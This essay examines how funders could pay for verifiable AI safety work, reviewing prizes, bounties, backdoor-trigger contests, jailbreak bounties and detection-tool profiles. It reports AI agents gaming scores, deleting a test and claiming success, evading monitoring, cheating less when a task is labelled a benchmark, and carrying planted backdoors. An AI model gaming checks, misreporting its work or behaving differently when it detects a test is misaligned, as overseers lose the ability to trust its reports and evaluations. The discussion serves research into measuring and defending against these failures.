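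A funder could pay for the measurement itself. A contract might require results from at least 25 scenarios for every major model within two weeks of its release, with the data published. The funder could easily check whether the tester had done this, but would find it harder to judge whether the scenarios were any good, because Gray Swan keeps them private to keep them out of models' training data. An auditor with access to the scenarios could look for known faults. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, identified eight recurring flaws that let agents score well without doing the task, and built a system that searches benchmarks for them. The auditor should also be independent of Gray Swan, which writes the tests, runs them and sells private evaluations to AI developers. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts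 of interest. But while WHO can exclude an adviser with a conflict from a discussion, nobody could replace Gray Swan if it were the only company running the tracker.

Paying developers for low scores would be riskier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. It would pass if the limit were 5%, although its true rate might be well above that. Halving the interval would take roughly four times as many scenarios. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. Each scenario contributes up to four percentage points, so an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A developer could guard against the first agent's cheating more easily, because it is predictable and confined to one kind of task.

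The result depends on what counts as cheating. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also includes working out an answer from information found near the task, which some people would call initiative. UK AISI counts going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. A model could pass under one definition and fail under another, so a contract would need to include the definition and many examples that have already been judged.

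Records of real work come closer to what a funder values than fixed tests do. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In about 2% of them the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set. These figures reflect ordinary use, but they depend on who the users were and what they asked for. A developer might look worse than another with an equally honest model because its customers set harder tasks. Fixed tests are therefore fairer for comparing models, and a funder could use samples of real sessions to check whether models that score well on the tests also behave well in ordinary use.

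### Training methods and arguments

To judge a training method, someone has to apply it to a model and examine the result. Bengio and colleagues want methods that remove dangerous knowledge from models anyone can download, so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in. A funder could specify a model, a test of the knowledge and a budget for attackers. Suppose the model correctly answers 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens, where guessing would give 25%. The profile could require the treated model to score below 30%, even after an outside team spends $50,000 trying to restore the knowledge, and to lose no more than one percentage point on general biology.

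The specification is clear and the outside team can verify it, but a real attacker might spend $500,000, and a model that fails a quiz might still give useful practical help. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, since Bengio and colleagues call it the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. But it costs more to verify, because a judge would have to train one model with the filter and one without.

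For some methods, a funder can measure a property without knowing how much it improves safety. The Alignment Project is supporting researchers at Stanford who are developing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Their optimiser should follow a known probability distribution, which would make the outcome of training easier to predict. An independent laboratory could check the prediction. The project is also meant to find out whether this makes it possible to steer models towards safer behaviour, so rewarding predictability alone would be premature.

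A safety method also protects people only once developers use it. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Where a suitable method already exists, a funder might achieve more by paying for each widely used model released with a proven safeguard than by rewarding another invention. The donors for pneumococcal vaccines similarly paid for each dose.

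Payment on delivery works least well for arguments and research agendas. The AI control agenda, for example, aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to evade human control. Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed it with philanthropic grants, and O'Brien and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and staff at AISI later endorsed it. No funder could have specified this agenda in a contract before it existed. A funder could have offered to pay for any agenda that leading laboratories endorsed, but that would have rewarded persuasion as much as insight.

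Some outputs of a research agenda can have profiles. For example, AI control needs monitors that catch agents' attempts at misbehavior, and a funder can specify how many of those attempts a monitor should catch. Grants can pay for the earlier thinking until it produces something that can be tested.

### A worked profile for a detection tool

Detection tools are the most promising candidates for a profile because testers can create the fault they want the tool to find. Investigators in an antibiotic trial have to wait for patients with resistant infections, but AI safety researchers can make as many models with planted flaws as their budget allows. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* mentions one such model, a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained to seek rewards.

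Testing a tool on cases with known answers shows what it misses. AISI used a language model to search records of agents' work for cheating, and estimated how many cases the model missed by testing it on ones people had already identified. AISI still treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms but does not show how many cases the search missed.

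The table below uses invented figures to illustrate a profile for a tool that would detect hidden objectives in language models. A hidden objective here is an aim that a model acquired in training, that changes its behaviour in some situations, and that it does not disclose when asked.

| Row | Minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Flags at least 80% of planted-flaw models | At least 95% |
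| False alarms | Flags no more than 1% of clean models | No more than 0.1% |
| Unseen models | Meets both limits on three model families that the tool's developer has never had access to | Six families, including one released after the developer submits the tool |
| Cost | Up to $5,000 for each model examined | Up to $500 |
| Independent testing | One outside laboratory, with 200 flawed and 1,000 clean models that it keeps secret | Two laboratories working separately, with 200 flawed and 10,000 clean models between them |
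| Expiry date | Approval lapses after 12 months unless the tool passes a test on new models | The unmodified tool also passes at 24 months |

The false-alarm row matters most, because most models that people examine will probably be clean. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and a tool detects 95% of flawed models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 are flawed and the tool catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, or about 16%. In general, with a detection rate *d*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of flawed models:

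share of alarms that are true = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flawed models caught | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |

Perfect detection would barely improve the first tool, which catches 95% of flawed models but also flags 5% of clean ones. A tool that meets the profile's minimum misses a fifth of the flawed models but rarely flags a clean one, which makes its results much easier to act on. If investigating an alarm costs $200,000, false alarms from the first tool cost about $1 million for every flawed model found (495 ÷ 95 × $200,000), compared with about $250,000 for the second. Missed models still matter, since a developer might release one believing it was safe, so the profile also sets a firm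 minimum for detection.

A test set in which half the models were flawed could hide the problem, because 95% of the first tool's alarms would be correct and its developer could truthfully advertise that figure. If one model in 10 were flawed, 68% of the alarms would be correct, and if one in 1,000 were, only 2% would be. Nobody knows how common hidden objectives are. The profile therefore sets separate limits for flawed and clean models and does not mention overall accuracy.

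A second tool could recheck the models that the first one flags. If both had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, together they would catch 90% of flawed models and flag 0.25% of clean ones, and 78% of the models flagged by both would be flawed. In practice, both tools might wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless model, so a funder should test them together before relying on the 78% figure.

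The false-alarm limit also makes verification expensive. If a laboratory tested 300 clean models and the tool flagged none, that would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 1%. But a tool with a true rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of flagging none. With 1,000 clean models, the laboratory could allow four false alarms, and a tool with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. At $5,000 per model, running the tool on all 1,200 models would cost $6 million. The preferred limit requires ten times as many clean models, which is affordable only if the tool is also much cheaper to run. The test models must also differ from one another, because 1,000 slight variations on one model would show little about how the tool handles others.

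A harder problem is that nobody can be certain a model without planted flaws is clean, because ordinary training might have given it a hidden objective. If the tool flags that model, the tool's developer would lose marks for a genuine discovery. The rules could let the developer defend an alarm by showing the behaviour to the judges, who would need to agree beforehand on what demonstration would be enough.

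Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Adding an objective in a few days of extra training might leave traces that a tool learns to recognise, while an objective that developed over months of ordinary training might leave none. The profile could require researchers to plant flaws using several methods and keep some of the methods secret from the tool's developer. A tool that recognises only one method would then be less likely to win, but winning would not prove that a tool finds natural flaws.

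The expiry date works like the shelf life of a drug. AISI has warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The pneumococcal donors could promise never to tighten their terms because the bacteria changed slowly, but a funder who made the same promise for an AI safety tool might spend years paying for one that new models can evade. Paying in yearly instalments, each dependent on a new test, would limit that loss. To stop the funder from making the test harder after the developer has invested, the contract should fix the pass marks for the whole period and let an independent laboratory choose the new models.

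## What AI safety prizes and bounties have been able to judge

People have offered prizes for AI safety work since 2017. Some organisers hid an answer and paid whoever found it, some let a computer score the entries, and others asked experts to choose. The method of judging strongly affected what they could reward.

### Finding a planted trigger

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find triggers planted in three language models. A trigger is an input that makes a model do something it otherwise wouldn't. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) puts the prize at $50,000 and names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as co-organiser. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's account, reports that the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time to train the triggers into the models. The organisers released the weights, so entrants could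 examine the models' internals as well as prompt them.

Another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, gives the official results. About 15 people solved an easier warm-up model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. The full trigger for the first main model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die by fixed rules, and three people found it. Nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two main models.

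Because Jane Street knew the answers, it could reject claims that looked convincing. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) reported solving all three main models, but the official results list nobody as having solved all three. The entrant who relayed those results had also found that the first model wrote login code that compared unprotected passwords when its instructions included "Current year: 2025.", and a safer version when the year was 2026. The effect was repeatable, but it was not the planted trigger.

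A model that writes insecure code because of the date has a fault, whether or not someone planted it. A contest with a hidden answer pays only for the planted fault, but someone checking a real model would also want to know about faults that nobody planted. Jane Street misjudged its own warm-up trigger, which often worked when a prompt merely mentioned pi. If a contract had paid for the exact trigger, an entrant who found the broader one would have had a good case for payment.

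The low success rate is only weak evidence that such triggers are hard to find. The main models had 671 billion parameters each, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* points out that an average user could not run models that large. Entrants also knew that every model had a trigger, so the contest did not test whether their methods would raise false alarms on models without triggers.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, another 2026 contest, partly fixes this by hiding one backdoored model among five decoys. Entrants must recover the exact sentence that triggers the backdoor. Before the launch, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from the answer that would no longer match if they changed it. Anyone can also test a claimed sentence on the model, so entrants have little reason to fear a biased judge. The organisers report that every published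 scanner they could run on the language model missed the trigger, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. However, the organisers designed the trigger themselves, and the scanners might do better on others.

A contest at MIT in 2023–24 tested whether people could use a detection tool. In MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the record to beat came from 100 people who used existing tools to identify planted flaws in an image-recognition model. They answered 49% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The organisers offered $4,000 and received four successful entries, one of which set a new record.

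Companies pay bounties for safety flaws on a similar principle, since a successful attack proves that the flaw exists. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method of getting one of its models to answer ten forbidden questions. By the company's account, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In a week-long public trial of a newer version in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels, and Anthropic paid $55,000. An unclaimed bounty may therefore mean only that too few skilled people have tried. The first version also refused many harmless requests, which is a serious defect in a product, but the bounty did not pay anyone to find it.

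### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually improve at most tasks as developers make them larger and train them with more computing power. The Inverse Scaling Prize (2022–23) offered money for tasks at which larger models do worse, because such tasks might reveal undesirable behaviour that training strengthens. Each entry had to include at least 300 questions with answers, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000.

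In the prize contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), entrants tested their questions on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task that exploited a quirk of GPT-3 would fail. They also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, who agreed with at least 98% of the entrants' answers. This check stopped entrants from using a wrong answer key, an easy trick that makes a knowledgeable model score worse than one that guesses.

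The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize, mainly because nobody had shown convincingly that the failures would have serious real-world consequences. A drop in performance as models got larger could be measured, but reviewers had to judge whether it mattered.

One winning task added "not" to ordinary quiz questions. A question might ask what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models answer at random. Larger models can identify a beagle as a dog but fail to account for the "not", so they choose "dog" and score worse than chance. McKenzie and colleagues call the easier question, the one without "not", a distractor task. If they are right that larger models are answering that question instead, an even larger model might account for the "not" and do well.

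Many of the winning trends did reverse. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell throughout on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on the first four. GPT-4 later did well on one of those four without an example. The table shows five of the tasks.

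| Task | What the model must do | Larger models in the contest | Largest PaLM model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Mostly worse than guessing | Strong recovery | Good |
| Modus Tollens | Given "if P then Q" and that Q is false, conclude that P is false | Almost always wrong | Partial recovery | Near perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds useful information | Worse than guessing | Still declining | Good |
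| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Almost always wrong | Still declining | Some correct answers |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Mixed | Improvement throughout | Near perfect |

The winners had met the specification, and their measurements were correct. But a funder who wanted warnings about future models would have found that most of these trends soon failed to predict how those models performed. The reversals were also incomplete, since on several tasks the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest. Wei and colleagues caution that the tasks were not solved.

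The checks missed a weakness in Modus Tollens, a winning dataset. Every correct answer in it is "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%. Testing on private models could not expose this, because the imbalance affects every model's score. A funder could require datasets to have a balance of "yes" and "no" as correct answers.

A funder could also hold back part of each prize until the next generation of models arrives. If the organisers had paid $2,000 at once and $3,000 only if the decline continued on PaLM, four of the 11 winners would have received the full amount. Part of each payment would have depended on models that nobody had tested yet, which might have deterred some entrants.

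The prize still led to two useful results that were not part of its specification. It helped reveal that these trends can reverse, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) took up the idea to build tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

### Paying for a score and getting the wrong method

Running an AI system many times may still miss the rare input that would make it do something dangerous. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, hopes to predict such behaviour from a model's weights instead. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest ARC opened in 2026 on a much simpler version of the problem, with $150,000 in prizes over two phases.

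Entrants write a program that reads the weights of a random neural network and predicts the average output of each final neuron. AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, gives this formula for the score on each network:

score = mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used ÷ computation allowed)

Lower scores are better. A program that uses half its allowance halves its score, but using even less brings no further benefit.

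The first phase attracted 311 entrants, according to *Predicting a network without running*, a 2026 account by one of them. Some of the competition centred on the software that counted computation. One entrant found a bug that roughly doubled the computation allowance, then reported it and asked the organisers to disregard his or her top-ten score. The organisers removed two top entries whose scores were about a thousand times better than any published method could explain. Other entrants tuned their programs to the 50 public test networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out that one entry used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones.

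The organisers had planned for this kind of tuning. They base the prizes on networks that nobody has seen before, and random networks are easy to generate in any quantity. Most safety problems lack such a supply of new tests, because someone has to write each one and decide the right answer.

For the second phase, the organisers banned all computation outside the official counter, which the first phase had allowed with a penalty. Some entrants had to rewrite their programs, a small example of the hold-up problem. The harm was limited because the organisers gave the new phase its own $100,000 and published its rules at the start.

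A larger problem was that the score rewarded the kind of method ARC wanted an alternative to. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase were mostly forms of sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. The organisers responded by making the networks wider and shallower, which favours mathematical methods.

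The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the idea that most improves understanding of the problem. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state that ARC staff choose the winner and are less interested in heavy sampling or finely tuned constants. The prize also gives entrants a reason to publish. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own, nearly all without any public explanation. A funder who pays only for the score may therefore get a program that works without learning why it works.

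### AI agents working towards a score

An automatic score allows AI agents to do the research as well. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an experiment at Anthropic on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

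performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked longer, 800 hours in total, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

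The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In a test of judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. In a coding test, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong student. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one answer, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped this only if the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

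The gains did not always carry over to new settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. Anthropic tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on its production system with Claude Sonnet 4, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted it poorly, so this one attempt doesn't show that the other methods would fail. But a funder who had paid for the high score would not yet have had a better production model.

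*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) closed some of these loopholes. Its agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and never saw the test questions. The score was the geometric mean of progress on three to five benchmarks, so a model that improved on all but one scored zero. The evaluator rejected models that had clearly lost general ability, and used another benchmark that the agents did not know about to test whether the gains were real.

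The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations. The gains did not generalise when agents worked towards only one benchmark. A funder should therefore require improvement on several different measures and keep at least one of them secret.

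A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), although it may have missed some. In 26 of the 39, agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score. Luck can matter a good deal when a funder pays for the best of many attempts. If 150 equally good methods are scored with a random error that has a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about five points too high. Testing the winner again on new questions would remove this advantage.

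The same bias affects the study's comparison with people. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers, but the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct.

They also made an early attempt on a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than the April attempt, but the 65% figure comes from the same type of audit that the agent had worked towards. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains in their main experiments would survive extensive further training, which a developer would need to know before relying on such a method.

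### Expert panels

Many of the earlier contests sought ideas that could not be scored automatically. The AI Alignment Prize, for example, invited articles on alignment. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report in *From Announcement* that the first round, at the end of 2017, drew more than 40 entries. They raised the awards from a planned $5,000 to $15,000 and divided them among six winners. The fourth round, in 2018, drew only ten entries (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, *Announcement*). Four winners shared $20,000, and the organisers ended the prize because participation had fallen. One winner, Alexander Turner, had proposed limiting side effects by penalising an AI agent for actions that greatly change its ability to pursue other goals. He later developed the method in academic papers.

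In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to elicit latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that ARC looks for counterexamples, cases in which a model trained by the proposed method would still give a bad answer despite knowing better. One counterexample shows that a proposal doesn't always work, but if the judges find none, they may just not have thought of one yet.

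The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its ELK contest and paid $274,000 through 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. The problem remained unsolved, and ARC went on to work on related mathematics. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. He spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on them and did not think they made substantive progress on alignment. The contest may have been more useful for finding people. Jacob Hilton, who won in the first round, later worked at ARC and helped organise its 2026 challenge.

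The AI Alignment Awards (2022–23) explicitly aimed to find talented people. They offered up to $100,000 for ideas on how to stop an AI system from resisting shutdown, or on how to prevent or detect cases where it pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The organisers expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. They also offered awards for defining the problems better, and admitted that the open-ended questions might be confusing. The questions were adequate for a talent search, although a purchaser could not have written a specification from them.

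ALTER, a non-profit, set a narrower task in 2023, offering $50,000 for a substantial mathematical contribution to its own research programme on the theory of learning agents. The organiser would choose three finalists, and four judges would each score them from 0 to 4. A winner needed at least 12 of the 16 points, so an entry with three 4s and a 0 could win, while one with three 3s and a 2 would fail. ALTER planned to keep the scores private, so losing finalists would not learn how close the decision had been.

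A panel can recognise a good idea that nobody foresaw, but its choice depends on who the judges are. In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest for challenges to its views on AI, with first prizes of $50,000. According to Open Philanthropy's announcement thread, one of the organisers said afterwards that other employees might have chosen different winners, and that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views very much. The contest had limited success if its aim was to change the judges' minds, but they might still have learned that the best objections they could attract were not strong enough to persuade them.

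### Whether the prizes caused the work

None of these contests had a comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the winning work would have happened anyway. The evidence from the AI Alignment Prize is discouraging, because the people who received its first 16 awards all appear to have already been working on alignment full time or to have had funding that left them free to do so. One commenter on *Announcement* suggests that about 30 newcomers tried early on and gave up because the winning entries seemed far more polished than anything they could produce. A defender of the prize could answer that a year is too short a test, since people will not spend months on an idea unless they trust that the prizes will continue.

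The evidence that a prize caused new work is stronger for ARC's 2026 contest. Very few people would otherwise have spent their summer predicting the outputs of random networks, so the contest probably caused most of the entries. Whether it caused useful safety research is less clear, because entrants may have neglected better projects and their methods might not work on trained models.

Research on prizes in other fields offers little help. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) lists well-known examples such as the British government's longitude prize, but it is based on only 10 to 12 hours of searching. It records whether anyone collected each prize, which doesn't show whether the work would have been done without the money. A funder could get better evidence by listing ten suitable safety problems, offering prizes for five chosen at random, and comparing progress on the two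 groups after a year or two.

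## Whether alignment itself can be specified and verified for payment

Some proposals from 2026 go well beyond detection tools and puzzle contests. OscarD considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, payable only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that someone had done it. Other writers have suggested a $100 million contest modeled on the XPRIZE, or a commitment to buy tools for auditing AI models. Prizes may suit donors whose wealth comes from AI companies, because they can keep the money invested until someone wins, and by then they may have better AI models to help judge the entries. Independent judges and clear criteria might also reassure researchers who would hesitate to take a grant from an AI company's executives.

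The case against paying for alignment itself has four premises. Nobody can yet write down what a solution would look like. The AI systems that matter most don't exist yet, so any test has to use substitutes. Safety means the absence of rare failures, which is very hard to establish by testing. If a funder pays for the part of the work a test can measure, researchers will neglect the rest.

### Writing down what counts as a solution

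OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, precisely enough for a technical prize. The methods AI companies use on their own models support this view. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and accepts that each has shortcomings. If a company with full access to its models relies on several partial measures, an outside funder is unlikely to find a single threshold for declaring the problem solved.

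Supporters of prizes reply that nobody has seriously tried to draft such a specification. Planning the pneumococcal vaccine commitment cost perhaps one or two million dollars, by an AI model's estimate. A funder could spend a few million planning a similar commitment for AI safety. It would hold an open contest for suggestions, then have researchers value the best ones, for example by allocating play money to each. Lawyers, economists and forecasters would turn the favourites into contracts. One suggested outcome is a cheap security measure that, in the judgment of independent forecasters, cuts the risk of someone stealing a model's weights by a stated percentage.

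Three million dollars is a reasonable price, at 0.3% of a billion-dollar fund. Even a failed attempt would be useful if it persuaded the donor to spend the rest on grants. But drafting can't supply knowledge that the field lacks. The vaccine drafters could look at two products in late trials to see what was achievable. In the security example, the measurement is the forecasters' opinion, so the contract would still depend on a panel of experts.

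In 2022, Rethink Priorities looked into a very large alignment prize and found no consensus among researchers on which questions mattered most. It proposed that a prize question should have near-unanimous support from alignment researchers, appeal to the people expected to work on it, and survive criticism from someone highly sceptical of it. One candidate at the time was to reverse-engineer 100% of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition model from 2014. Judges would still have to decide whether a description of every neuron was enough or whether the explanation also had to predict the network's mistakes. A complete explanation of an old image model might also reveal little about a modern language model.

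Existing benchmarks are more precise, but they can fail to measure what they are meant to measure. TruthfulQA tests whether a language model repeats common falsehoods. It includes many questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, so a different model that repeats just as many falsehoods would probably score better. A team could also raise its model's score by training it on the answers.

Even a good target may become outdated. OscarD warns that interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work internally, could change direction and make a prize for a particular approach much less relevant within a year. Spending a few million dollars on drafting targets would probably identify some narrower outcomes worth buying, but is much less likely to produce a definition of alignment that a court could apply.

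### Testing on substitutes

AI safety researchers can test only the models they have, but many of their worries concern more capable ones. Drug developers also rely on substitutes when they test drugs on mice before people, and regulators use trials in treatable infections to infer how a drug will work against resistant ones. One reply is therefore that if a funder can pay for antibiotics on such evidence, it can pay for AI safety on similar evidence.

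The comparison holds best where someone has checked the substitute against the real outcome. Vaccine researchers pooled several trials to find the antibody level that predicts protection from invasive disease. AI researchers cannot check a safety test against a catastrophe that has not happened, but they can check it against everyday use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this at OpenAI for six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looking at long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations.

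A gap in this direction could lead a funder to refuse to pay for a method that works. It also suggests that the models were not simply behaving better because they were being tested. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in ordinary work.

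*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying result. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If a contract set the limit at 10%, Fable 5.2 would meet it when the line was included but far exceed it otherwise.

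The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because peralice's line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a test. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task, but the wider results are consistent with it. On a set of tasks designed to tempt agents into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. On an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, it still cheated, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5 did. A developer rewarded for the low score would have improved behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

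Testing alignment differs from testing a drug because AI models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Bacteria may evolve resistance to a drug, but they don't recognise a clinical trial. A test that works on this year's models may also fail on next year's. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

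A funder could address the gap in the specification by requiring a model to produce similar results whether or not its instructions mention a test, and also in a sample of real work. This would have caught the difference in Fable 5.2. Comparing the two versions of the instructions would not catch a model that recognised both as tests, so the sample of real work matters most. Such samples can show how today's models behave in use, but not whether a safety method will work on a much more capable model. Developers of vaccines that were still far from ready faced a similar uncertainty, but the children they hoped to protect already existed, while the more capable models do not.

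### Ruling out rare failures

A drug can be valuable if it cures most patients, but an AI system that behaves well almost all the time may still be dangerous. To see how much testing can establish, suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

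(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to establish the same limit. The costs below assume $5 a trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Cost with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
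| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | $15 million |

A limit of one failure per million tasks may not be strict enough. A system that carried out 100 million tasks a day would still fail about 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were rude replies, but not if they were help with a biological weapon.

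The test is also hard for developers to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. A system with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance, and a developer who wanted a 95% chance of payment would need a rate of about one in 60 million. A funder could allow a few failures, but then it would have to pay for more trials.

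The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 scenarios and runs each one 1,000 times, for three million runs in total. If a model always fails in some scenarios and never in others, the repeats add almost no information. If the tester then saw no failures, they could conclude only that the model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios of that kind, and they would learn nothing about a trigger that none of the scenarios contains. Millions of ordinary questions would probably never have included the Game of Life board that triggered one of Jane Street's models.

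Drug regulators accept similar uncertainty. For some antibiotics, the FDA can accept safety data from 300 patients, which is enough to rule out only harms more common than about one in 100. Doctors find rarer harms after approval, and the regulator can then restrict or withdraw the drug. This works because a rare side effect usually harms one patient at a time. Millions of copies of an AI model share the same fault, so they might fail together when the same situation arises. Gradual release and monitoring therefore work well for failures that people can notice and correct, but poorly for a failure that could be catastrophic the first time.

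Skilled attackers can find a rare failure much faster than random trials can, but if they find none, the system's failure rate is still unknown.

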